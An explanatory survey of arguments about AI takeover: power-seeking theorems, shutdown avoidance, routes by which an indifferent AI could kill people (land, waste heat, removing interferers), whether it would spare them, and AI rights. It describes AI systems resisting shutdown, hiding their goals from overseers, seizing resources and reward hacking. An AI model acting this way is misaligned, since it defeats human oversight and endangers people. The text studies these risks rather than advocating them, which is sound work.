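Turner had by then raised a more basic problem with applying such theorems to trained systems. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Turner discussed in a footnote to the paper with Tadepalli, argues that a system trained with rewards need not end up pursuing reward. Rewards determine how the system's internal settings change during training. This influences how it will behave in new situations, but doesn't guarantee that it will try to maximise reward there. A trained system might therefore not avoid shutdown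 even if doing so would earn the most reward. It might also resist shutdown even if its reward function favours accepting it.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for the effects of training. They consider only goals that are consistent with the rewards the system received in training, rather than every possible goal, and assume that it learns one of these. They then consider a new situation where the system can either shut down or avoid doing so. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

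Training may not settle which goal an AI has learned. If nobody tried to switch off a warehouse robot during training, "move the boxes" and "move the boxes, but stop when told to" would have earned it the same rewards. If its training had included many shutdown requests, with a reward for obeying them, "move the boxes" would no longer match the behaviour that was rewarded. Krakovna and Kramar's result is therefore most worrying for situations unlike anything in training. It also assumes that the system has learned a goal, and not just a collection of habits.

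### Goals of any kind

The theorems about shutdown assume that goals are rewards attached to states, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems assume a world made of regions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes neither assumption. Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, in which its choices alternate with chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Its goal can be any utility function over those outcomes. At each point in the tree, the agent can bring about a range of lotteries, meaning sets of odds over the final outcomes, and the wider that range, the more power it has.

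Tarsney then draws a utility function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utility functions, and give no chance to an agent that values every outcome equally. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If the extra lotteries let the agent do at least slightly better whatever it wants, it is practically certain to choose that position, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival usually meets this condition, because a surviving agent can either do nothing, with roughly the same results as being dead, or do something better. Money, energy and computing power meet it if they help with every possible goal, though Tarsney grants that this is an idealisation.

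Gallow's objection that anything is useful if an agent gives up nothing to get it also applies to power. Tarsney replies that the results also show that agents will give up something for power, but concedes that real choices seldom offer one position with all the advantages of another. Nearly every choice opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose.

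The proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster would rule out the disaster. An agent that wants only one outcome would raise that outcome's chance to 25%, because ruling out a different outcome would raise it only to about 11%. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing whether such agents tend to be easy or hard to please, which cannot be derived from the mathematics of power.

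The exception is an agent that could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. No other position could offer much that this one doesn't, so almost any maximiser would have reason to seek it unless the attempt had serious downsides or the maximiser's prospects were already very good. The theorems are therefore most informative about the unstoppable superintelligence in the extinction argument, and much less so about systems with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other things they may want.

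Tarsney still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and has a random goal. He does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and allows that they may have predictable values that make them uninterested in power. An agent could also dislike seeking power for its own sake, so it might not seek power however useful that would be. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect this dislike than a love of power.

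The theorem also doesn't show whether others lose power when the agent gains it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping that one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way to each other. Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when an agent with an unknown goal would have reason to take power away from others.

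## How would a harmless goal end in people's deaths?

A machine with no interest in people might still kill them if it had a use for the land they live on, just as people who normally leave beetles alone kill them when they build where the beetles live.

### Why omitting people doesn't protect them

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) warned that a system whose objective depends on only a few of the many variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result very bad.

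Suppose a machine has ten units of land to divide between factories, *x*, and habitat, *y*. Habitat here means all the land that people live on, including farms, homes and forests. The true value of a division is

$$V = \ln x + \ln y, \qquad x + y = 10$$

The natural logarithm, ln, rises steeply at first and then more and more slowly, so the first unit of factories or habitat matters far more than the tenth. As the amount of either approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. An even split between factories and habitat is best for people, but the machine's objective includes only factories.

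| Factories (*x*) | Habitat (*y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the world starts with one unit of factories, the first four units of habitat the machine converts make people better off, so anyone judging it by results would conclude that its objective was good. After that, every conversion does more harm than good, but the machine's score keeps rising as before. Going from 9 units of factories to 9.9 raises the score by a tenth and destroys nine-tenths of the remaining habitat.

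In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the world is a list of attributes that people care about. People always want more of each, but limited resources force them to trade one off against another. A robot receives an objective that counts some attributes and omits at least one. The paper proves that if the robot's changes to the world settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and get a higher score.

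That isn't always a disaster, since people might not miss the omitted attributes much. A second theorem gives conditions that guarantee one. The main condition, called compactness, means roughly that for any level of well-being, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or leaves the world below that level. The theorem also requires that at least one omitted attribute have a low enough minimum. When both conditions hold, the robot eventually pushes the world below any given level of well-being, however low, whichever attributes the designers chose to count.

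Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. The site's total value rises, levels off and then falls as the system diverts attention from diversity and well-being. Putting any other pair of the four attributes into the objective also eventually leads to a loss.

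The land example meets both conditions, because land is limited and the value of habitat falls without limit as *y* approaches zero. If a mountain range kept two units of habitat out of the machine's reach, the true value would end at 2.77, which is less than the ideal 3.22 but more than the 2.20 people started with.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the theorem therefore shows what would happen if the floors were low, but not that they are low. Neth also points out that compactness rules out views that set a limit on how bad things can get, though an incomplete objective can clearly do damage on those views too. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. In that case, a robot that pursues its objective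 to the end leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing.

Actual Balance is easy to accept when the question is survival. People have habitat today and would die without it, and no number of factories could make up for their deaths.

The theorem's most important assumption is that having more of any attribute uses up resources that could have gone to another. It therefore assumes that attributes conflict, and does not prove it. In reality, some attributes are unrelated and some help each other. A machine with no use for deserts has no reason to clear them of people, and one that depends on human workers has a reason to feed those workers even if its objective doesn't mention them. Russell was right to write "often" rather than "always". NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but its meta-review, which summarizes the referees' opinions, also records a concern about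 how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective or stops the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that harm is no longer guaranteed if people can watch the results and intervene. Regular updates can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing, each new objective counts the attributes that people currently care about most, and the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can react. In the land example, people would stop the machine at five units. The argument for disaster therefore also depends on people losing control.

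Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that an incomplete objective becomes more dangerous as the AI pursuing it becomes more capable. They study fixed objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. A robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximised some random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designers give it an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

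They also prove that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount produces good outcomes. A machine able to convert only four units of land would have stopped at the even split. But they call an outcome "catastrophic" when it has little value to the designer, which need not involve any deaths. The result also concerns agents that maximise the objective their developers produce, and as Turner points out, a trained system need not pursue its reward.

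### Land, energy and materials

Whether machines' needs conflict with people's depends on physical quantities such as energy and land. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2×10<sup>13</sup> watts. Suppose machines used the same amount and got it from solar panels that delivered 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and weather. The panels would take up about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain, and people could set aside that much desert. If the machines' energy use then kept doubling, the panels would cover about two-fifths of the world's land after seven doublings and more than four-fifths after eight. The machines could float panels on the sea or launch them into space, but if they were indifferent to people, they would do so only when it took fewer resources or less time than taking farmland.

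People could also starve without losing any land. Modern farms depend on diesel, electricity and synthetic fertiliser, and cities depend on pumps to bring in water and lorries to bring in food. A machine that diverted enough fuel and power to its own projects would cause a famine.

Living things store energy. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. He argues that even this small gain is enough, because an indifferent machine doesn't have to choose between the sun and the biosphere. It will take both if the biosphere yields more energy than collecting it uses. Soares and Benson-Tilsen call this a "cheap lunch" in their joint paper. Soares adds that a machine that enclosed the sun to capture its light would freeze the Earth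 without touching any living thing.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies in a comment on Soares's post that the energy in the biosphere is negligible. He finds it much more plausible that the by-products of fast industrial growth would wreck the climate than that a machine would enclose the sun. But he thinks resources could matter a lot in a war between powerful AI systems. Growing a few days faster would gain their society as a whole almost nothing, but it could give one side a much larger share. Christiano considers such a conflict the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover.

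Competition between machines is a stronger argument for the land and energy route than the ten days of sunlight. A machine in a race might be defeated if it accepted a small delay to spare people. A single machine with no rivals could wait, though it might not choose to.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The temperature it needs in order to shed a given amount of heat therefore rises with the fourth root of that amount. If machines add heat equal to a fraction *q* of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the warming is

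$$\Delta T = T\left[(1+q)^{1/4} - 1\right]$$

Here *T* is about 255 kelvin (K), the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space. A change of one kelvin equals a change of one degree Celsius.

The Earth absorbs about 1.2×10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, 6,000 times what humanity uses. Six doublings of today's energy use would add heat equal to about 1% of that sunlight and warm the planet by about 0.6 K. Ten doublings would warm it by about 10 K, several times the warming people have caused so far. Just under thirteen doublings would add as much heat as all the sunlight the Earth absorbs and warm the planet by about 48 K. The average surface temperature would then be above 60 °C, and people could not live or grow crops outdoors.

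Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the same fourth-root formula for the temperature of the ground, which averages about 288 K. This gives slightly more warming, 0.7 K for the 1% case and 54 K when the added heat equals the absorbed sunlight. They checked the formula against climate simulations of the heat that people might release in the United States and western Europe by 2100. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K, so the formula may underestimate the warming. It leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour, which add to the warming.

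The effect is tiny today. Balbi and Lingam put humanity's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. If waste heat doubled six times, the two would be about equal.

The danger therefore depends on how fast energy use grows. If it grows by 1% a year, Balbi and Lingam find that an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about a thousand years, leaving plenty of time to change course. Machines that build more machines could grow much faster. A guest on a podcast from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that a self-replicating economy could double about once a year if labour were free. At that rate, thirteen doublings would take about thirteen years. The planet would take longer to reach the temperatures above because the oceans would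 need decades to warm, though the land would heat up sooner.

How much the machines heat the planet also depends on their energy source. Balbi and Lingam explain that solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight the Earth would have absorbed anyway, and add heat mainly by being darker than what they cover. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, so even a completely black planet would absorb only about 43% more than now. To add as much heat as the Earth now absorbs from sunlight, machines would need another source, such as nuclear fusion or sunlight collected in space and beamed down. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine self-replicating factories spreading across shallow sea floors, powered by geothermal energy or by fusion using hydrogen from the water. Such factories could overheat the planet while taking up hardly any farmland, whereas solar-powered machines would run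 out of land before they produced that much heat.

Computers need cooling, so the machines might move their hottest work into space or slow their growth on Earth to avoid overheating the planet. But processors routinely run at temperatures that would kill a person, so heat could kill people well before it hindered the machines. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, lists boiling oceans among the ways that industrial expansion could kill people by default. By Balbi and Lingam's version of the formula, less than one further doubling would bring the average surface temperature to 100 °C.

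The calculation shows that ordinary growth can make the Earth uninhabitable without anyone intending it, but not that growth would continue for long enough to do so. People would notice the first few degrees of warming, so this would lead to extinction only if they could no longer shut down the machines by then.

### Air and water

An industry can also change the air and water in ways that nobody planned. In the 1930s, manufacturers who wanted to keep food cold safely began to use chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, largely because these gases were neither poisonous nor flammable. Decades later, chemists worked out that the gases destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

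A machine economy could alter the atmosphere in the same way, through the gases its factories gave off. It might also do so on purpose, because oxygen and moisture corrode metal, and machines that don't breathe could benefit from drier air with less oxygen. It might lower rivers by using their water to cool its computers, or pollute them with waste from its mines. Nobody can calculate these effects the way they can calculate waste heat, because they depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. This is therefore the least certain of the physical routes, though it is also hard to rule out.

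Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, and the ozone layer is recovering. This was possible because researchers had found the problem, people cared about it, and governments had authority over the factories. If a machine indifferent to people controlled the factories, it might still find the problem, since it could understand the chemistry as well as any chemist. But it would have no reason to fix it unless ultraviolet light damaged its equipment.

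### Removing people who might interfere

Taking farmland, heating the planet and polluting the air would kill people as a by-product. A machine might also kill people because their deaths would be useful to it. Greenblatt similarly separates deaths from industrial expansion from killings that help an AI take or keep power.

People could threaten a machine's plans by attacking its equipment or by building another AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to make sure that nobody can set off nuclear weapons near its infrastructure. They say preventing rival AIs is urgent because people control how soon one appears. A young AI might therefore have to act before it was ready.

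This can happen even if the AI never expands. An AI whose only goal was to keep one building full of computers running forever would never cover the farmland or warm the oceans, but it might still regard people as a danger to the building.

However, a machine could stop people from interfering without killing them, for example by seizing the factories that make advanced chips or by keeping watch on everyone. Soares argues that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop every secret attempt to build a rival. A commenter on his post replies that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. The reply is persuasive for a machine that already controls the planet, since guards would then take a negligible share of its resources. It is less persuasive for a weaker machine in the middle of a fight, which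 might have no guards to spare. Christiano thinks that relatively weak AI systems might kill many people during a takeover, for example by carrying out threats meant to make others give in.

Current AI systems depend on people. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power plants that supply the systems' electricity. This dependence protects people only until machines can run the power plants, mines and chip factories by themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to work towards that independence, at first by hiring people for small tasks that arouse no suspicion.

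One route could also lead to another. People who saw their crops failing and the seas warming would probably try to destroy the machines responsible. A machine that had ignored people until then would now have a reason to fight them.

### What happened to other species

People have harmed other species as a side effect of pursuing ordinary goals. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on the coastal dunes of San Francisco, died out in the early 1940s after the city spread over them. The builders wanted houses and streets, and had nothing against the butterfly. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) makes the same comparison with orangutans. Most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, but people destroy their forests to use the land for something else.

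The history of extinction supports one step of the argument, that a more capable species can wipe out another without malice and sometimes without noticing, but it is weaker evidence that AI would wipe out people. The Xerces blue could live only in one small area. People live on every inhabited continent, store food, and can grow crops under glass. They are more like rats and pigeons, which thrive in cities where other animals can't live. A machine would have to change nearly the whole planet to kill everyone through loss of habitat, which is why the number of doublings matters so much.

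Unlike orangutans whose forest is being cleared, people could understand what was happening to them and organise against it, though a machine that expected resistance would have a reason to remove them first. People also choose how to build and train AI systems, and can decide not to build one, whereas orangutans had no part in designing human beings.

Human concern has also helped some animals survive. Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that many of the remaining ones are alive because some people enjoy having them around. People protect some orangutans in reserves for a similar reason. These examples are reassuring about AI only if a machine would care about people at least that much.

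In one respect, the comparison makes the danger look smaller than it is. People need pollinating insects, fertile soil and clean water, so they have had a selfish reason not to destroy too much of nature. A machine with its own power supply and factories would need none of these.

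## Would a powerful AI have any reason to spare people?

An AI that had taken control could probably keep people alive while giving up very little. But it would need some reason to give up even that much, such as a slight concern for people or the prospect of trading with them.

### What sparing the Earth would cost

The Sun shines in every direction, and the Earth catches only the light that falls on its disc. For a planet of radius *r* at a distance *d* from the Sun, the share is

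$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{r}{2d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose less than a billionth of its energy. Some opponents of slowing AI development conclude that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone, because the rest of the solar system has so many resources.

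Yudkowsky replied in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. The billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of that fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but that is no reason to expect him to. Similarly, an AI with no interest in people would close the gap, because leaving it open would make the AI very slightly worse off. If the AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because feeding everyone takes so little energy. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone. Growing the food takes perhaps a hundred times more, which is still less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

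The share of sunlight also doesn't account for the delay that sparing people would cause. An AI's first mines, factories and launch sites would be on Earth, so keeping the planet habitable would slow its early growth, however much room there is in space. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a delay means a permanent loss for an AI that wants as much as possible. The universe is expanding, so the later an AI sets out, the fewer distant galaxies it can reach.

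The AIs would still give up little. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and would shrink to days or hours if AI progress were as explosive as he takes Yudkowsky and Soares to expect. Greenblatt estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that the delay would probably be less than a month, and that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. They would give up even less by keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled.

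These estimates assume a patient AI that isn't in the kind of race that worries Christiano. Suppose two AIs each control an economy that doubles every year. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its economy ends up about 6% smaller than its rival's. If the economies double every month, the same pause leaves it with an economy half the size of its rival's. Greenblatt accepts that people might not survive such a race unless the AIs agreed to hold back. An AI too impatient to wait a month might not spare people either, though it would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal.

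Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI would have reason to hurry because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. Speed matters most while people or rival AIs can still interfere. Once the AI's position is secure, a month's delay would add little risk.

### Slight kindness

Sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that, Christiano argues, even a tiny preference for doing so would be enough. In his reply to Soares, he puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and says people would spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He argues that training produces messy preferences, which could easily include a little concern for the civilisation that built the AI. He can imagine putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not 10%. He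 acknowledges that, by the same reasoning, a slight preference for people being dead would be enough for the AI to kill them.

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it care a lot. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but it might satisfy that preference by replacing people with a version it liked better. Similarly, people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals didn't suffer. Christiano answers that someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will normally try something else. Soares said the discussion had shifted his expectations somewhat, from an AI killing people towards it keeping them and warping them.

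Christiano is more persuasive on this point, because the wish not to be killed is one of the easiest human preferences to recognise. However, his evidence that intelligent minds tend to be kind comes only from humans, who also slaughter animals for food. Human kindness protects animals mainly when people have little to gain by killing them.

An AI that cares slightly about people may also be unwilling to give up even a small share of its resources to spare them, for the same reason that a small penalty for each death didn't stop the paperclip machine. In an example from a comment on Greenblatt's notes, an AI loses one point for each person it kills and gains a thousand for each star it uses, so eight billion deaths matter as much to it as eight million stars. If it could eventually reach 10<sup>20</sup> stars, and sparing people would delay it enough to lose a billionth of them, it would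 lose a hundred billion stars, so it would let everyone die.

Now suppose that each extra star matters less to the AI than the one before, and that its score is the natural logarithm of its resources. Losing a billionth of them lowers the score by a billionth of a point, however many stars there are. Any concern for human survival worth more than that would then save everyone. The case for slight kindness works well for such an AI, but may fail for one that values every star equally. Greenblatt acknowledges that the result depends on the AI's exact preferences.

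An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them because it expected to meet aliens who would trade something for them. Greenblatt also counts "acausal trade", in which an AI helps beings it can never contact, on the theory that beings who reason the same way will advance its goals in return. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, but he calls one version of the acausal argument "mumbojumbo". Either kind of trade would require partners who wanted these particular people alive, rather than just happy beings of some kind, which the AI could supply with fewer resources.

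### What trade guarantees

People might also survive by being useful. In economics, the law of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. For example, a machine that is better than a person at both making solar panels and repairing robots might still gain by dividing the work with that person.

| | Panels per hour | Repairs per hour |
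|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to do one repair, it could make ten panels. In the hour a repair takes the person, they could make only one. If the machine gives the person five panels for each repair, it makes ten more panels and gives away five. The person gets five panels for an hour's work instead of one, so both are better off.

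The law doesn't guarantee that five panels will buy enough food. The machine will never pay more than ten panels for a repair, because above that price it would do the job itself. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds a similar limit for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, where wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. Suppose the land that feeds the person could earn the machine twenty panels for every hour the person works. Anyone growing food there would have to outbid the machine, and even a wage of ten panels would not be enough.

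Matthew Barnett, an economics writer and researcher, makes this argument with a standard model in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every job. Output depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*, and the wage is what one more worker adds to output:

$$\text{wage} = a\,A\,L^{a-1}K^{b}W^{c}, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

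Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and AI workers increase the supply of labour a thousandfold. If capital doesn't grow, wages fall by 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages only halve, and technology that doubled productivity would make up the loss. Barnett therefore thinks wages could avoid falling for many years, but not after technology nears its physical limits if land and energy are still scarce. He puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

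In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much richer even as wages collapse, because people also have income from investments and other sources. But people can live on shares and pensions only while somebody enforces their claims, so their prediction assumes that powerful AIs will respect human property.

An AI that could ignore property rights would compare trading with taking. In the example, the machine gains five panels from each hour of trade, but it would gain twenty by seizing the land. It would do better to seize the land if doing so used up fewer than fifteen panels for each hour of trade it gave up. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas, where the land could be worth more to the newcomers than the labour of the people living there. The law of comparative advantage assumes that both parties go on existing,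 which is why it didn't protect horses when cars replaced them.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that human labour could keep its value for longer than many people expect. Its example is an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. If the AI is short of computer chips, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it does better to use the power itself and "let humans starve in the dark". Trade therefore protects people best while chips are what limits the AI, and would stop protecting them if the machines kept multiplying until energy and land ran short.

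### Could legal rights make peace pay?

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose changing the law to make trade with AIs more attractive than war. AI systems are currently property, so a company can switch off or retrain any system whose goals it dislikes, which gives such a system reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, both get 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, they get 1,000 each. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 points instead of 3,000.

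A treaty would not solve this, because no court would be left to punish the winner for breaking it. A promise not to switch AIs off would also be hard to believe, since people could withdraw it later. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. These rights would allow a long series of small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, and courts can enforce deals of that size. If each deal is worth three points to each side, each would have more than 5,000 points after 1,667 deals, which is more than a successful surprise attack would bring.

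Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, adds that rights would make AIs more honest. An AI that expects people to shut it down for having the wrong goals has a reason to hide those goals. Barnett thinks an AI with secure legal rights could state its goals openly and bargain for what it wants.

The model depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But if the first deal is worth 3 points and each later one is worth at least 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to no more than 5,000 points (3/0.0006), so attacking is at least as good. The model also fixes the value of winning at 5,000 points while the value of trade grows for ever, although a real winner could keep the land and factories and go on profiting from them. Salib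 and Goldstein acknowledge that if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best response.

The balance of power matters even more. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives each of them more. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it can expect 98% from fighting, so it would accept a peaceful split only if people kept at most 2%. If the AI was sure to win and the war would destroy nothing, it would have no reason to leave them anything.

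Salib and Goldstein concede that rights can't secure peace with an arbitrarily powerful AI, or once people have nothing left to sell. They would also deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves, because either could upset the balance. Their proposal is strongest for AIs that people can still hurt and that still need people. It might prevent a war with such AIs and so give people more time, but it can't replace concern for people in an AI that no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that rivalry between superintelligences would help either, because AIs that had agreed to divide resources among themselves would not want to share them with newcomers.

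### How many people would die?

An AI could take control without killing everyone. Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act badly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. "Death" in these estimates includes changing people against their will so drastically that they might as well have died. The risk of extinction has three parts:

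| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including efforts to keep power | 5% |

The figure for industrial expansion comes from the argument about slight kindness. Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because somebody would give it something in return. He estimates a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough, for instance because AIs are racing each other. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that people are safe from industrial expansion. He raises this to about 75% because the AI might care a lot, or might not want to expand quickly. In the remaining 25% of cases, expansion kills a large share of people, and in more than half of those it kills everyone.

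Slight kindness does much less to reduce deaths from the takeover itself, because sparing people then might make the AI lose. If the AI's later expansion doesn't wipe people out, Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about a quarter of them on average. Like Christiano, he thinks weaker AIs would probably kill more. Failed takeovers could also kill many people.

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three, then lowered it. The result also depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. The commenter who proposed the example about stars puts that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 12.5% instead of 85% lowers the chance that slight kindness protects people from industrial expansion from about 70% to 10%. The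 85% and the 10–15% are both judgements about what training would produce.

Greenblatt's numbers apply only to takeovers in which AIs seize power, not to cases where AIs acquire it through trade and mostly keep their side of the deals. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Barnett describes a "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose most of their share of wealth and influence but keep their lives and legal rights. People would still depend on the AIs to keep respecting those rights once the AIs were strong enough to ignore them.

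## Would a limited goal or a penalty on side effects prevent it?

A limited goal or a penalty on side effects can help, but neither reliably makes a very capable system safe. A machine whose goal is only to make a fixed number of paperclips can still use extra resources to make sure it reaches that number. A penalty on side effects has to count the right changes and give them the right weight, and nobody has found a general way to do either. In tests published in 2026, AI agents often damaged things their users had never mentioned, although most did this much less often when someone pointed out the hazard.

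### A million paperclips and no more

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI asked to make a million paperclips, instead of as many as possible, may carry on after reaching its target. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its records might be wrong. Checking again therefore has a higher expected utility than stopping.

Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if it makes exactly a million paperclips and 0 if it doesn't. When it finishes, it is 99.9% sure of its count. Each recount with better equipment removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, so the first raises its certainty to 99.99% and the second to 99.999%. It prefers even the tenth recount to stopping, just as the disease machine prefers to run extra tests. Asking for fewer paperclips doesn't help. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, makes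 the same point about a goal of making ten.

Bostrom's argument shows that limiting the number of paperclips an AI makes doesn't limit the resources it might use to check that it has made them. After a few recounts, most of the remaining doubt comes from stranger possibilities, such as somebody tampering with the sensors. To rule those out, the AI might seek a guarded warehouse and control over anyone who could get in. Bostrom doesn't specify how many resources it would use before it could no longer become more certain.

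A small penalty for effort would end the recounting early. If the effort of each recount reduced utility by 0.0005, the first would be worth doing because it adds 0.0009, but the second would not because it adds only 0.00009. The penalty would have to cover everything the machine could use, including work it got others to do. It would also make the machine favour a plan that hurt people over one that didn't, if the harmful plan took less effort.

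Developers can also limit how far ahead a system plans, which gives it less reason to store up resources for later. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training that ignores results beyond a short period. In experiments with language-model agents, combining this training with approval from an overseer prevented some multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The overseer then has to judge whether each step is good for the long run, which is hard if the system understands the work better than the overseer does.

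### Settling for good enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan that meets some standard. If the standard is a 99% chance of success, the paperclip machine can stop without recounting its paperclips. But seizing the world's steel mills may also meet that standard, and so does building a maximiser to do the job. A satisficer's behaviour therefore depends on how it chooses among the acceptable plans.

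The earlier off-switch example shows how much this matters. With nine other final states, a maximiser accepts being off 10% of the time. A satisficer that picks at random among the states with a reward above 0.5, the middle of the range, also accepts being off only 10% of the time, because nothing distinguishes the off state from the other nine. But a satisficer with the same standard accepts being off about half the time if it considers that state first and looks further only when that isn't good enough.

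### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a more careful design called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designers start with a range of ordinary actions, weighted, for instance, by how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction *q*, such as the top tenth when *q* = 0.1.

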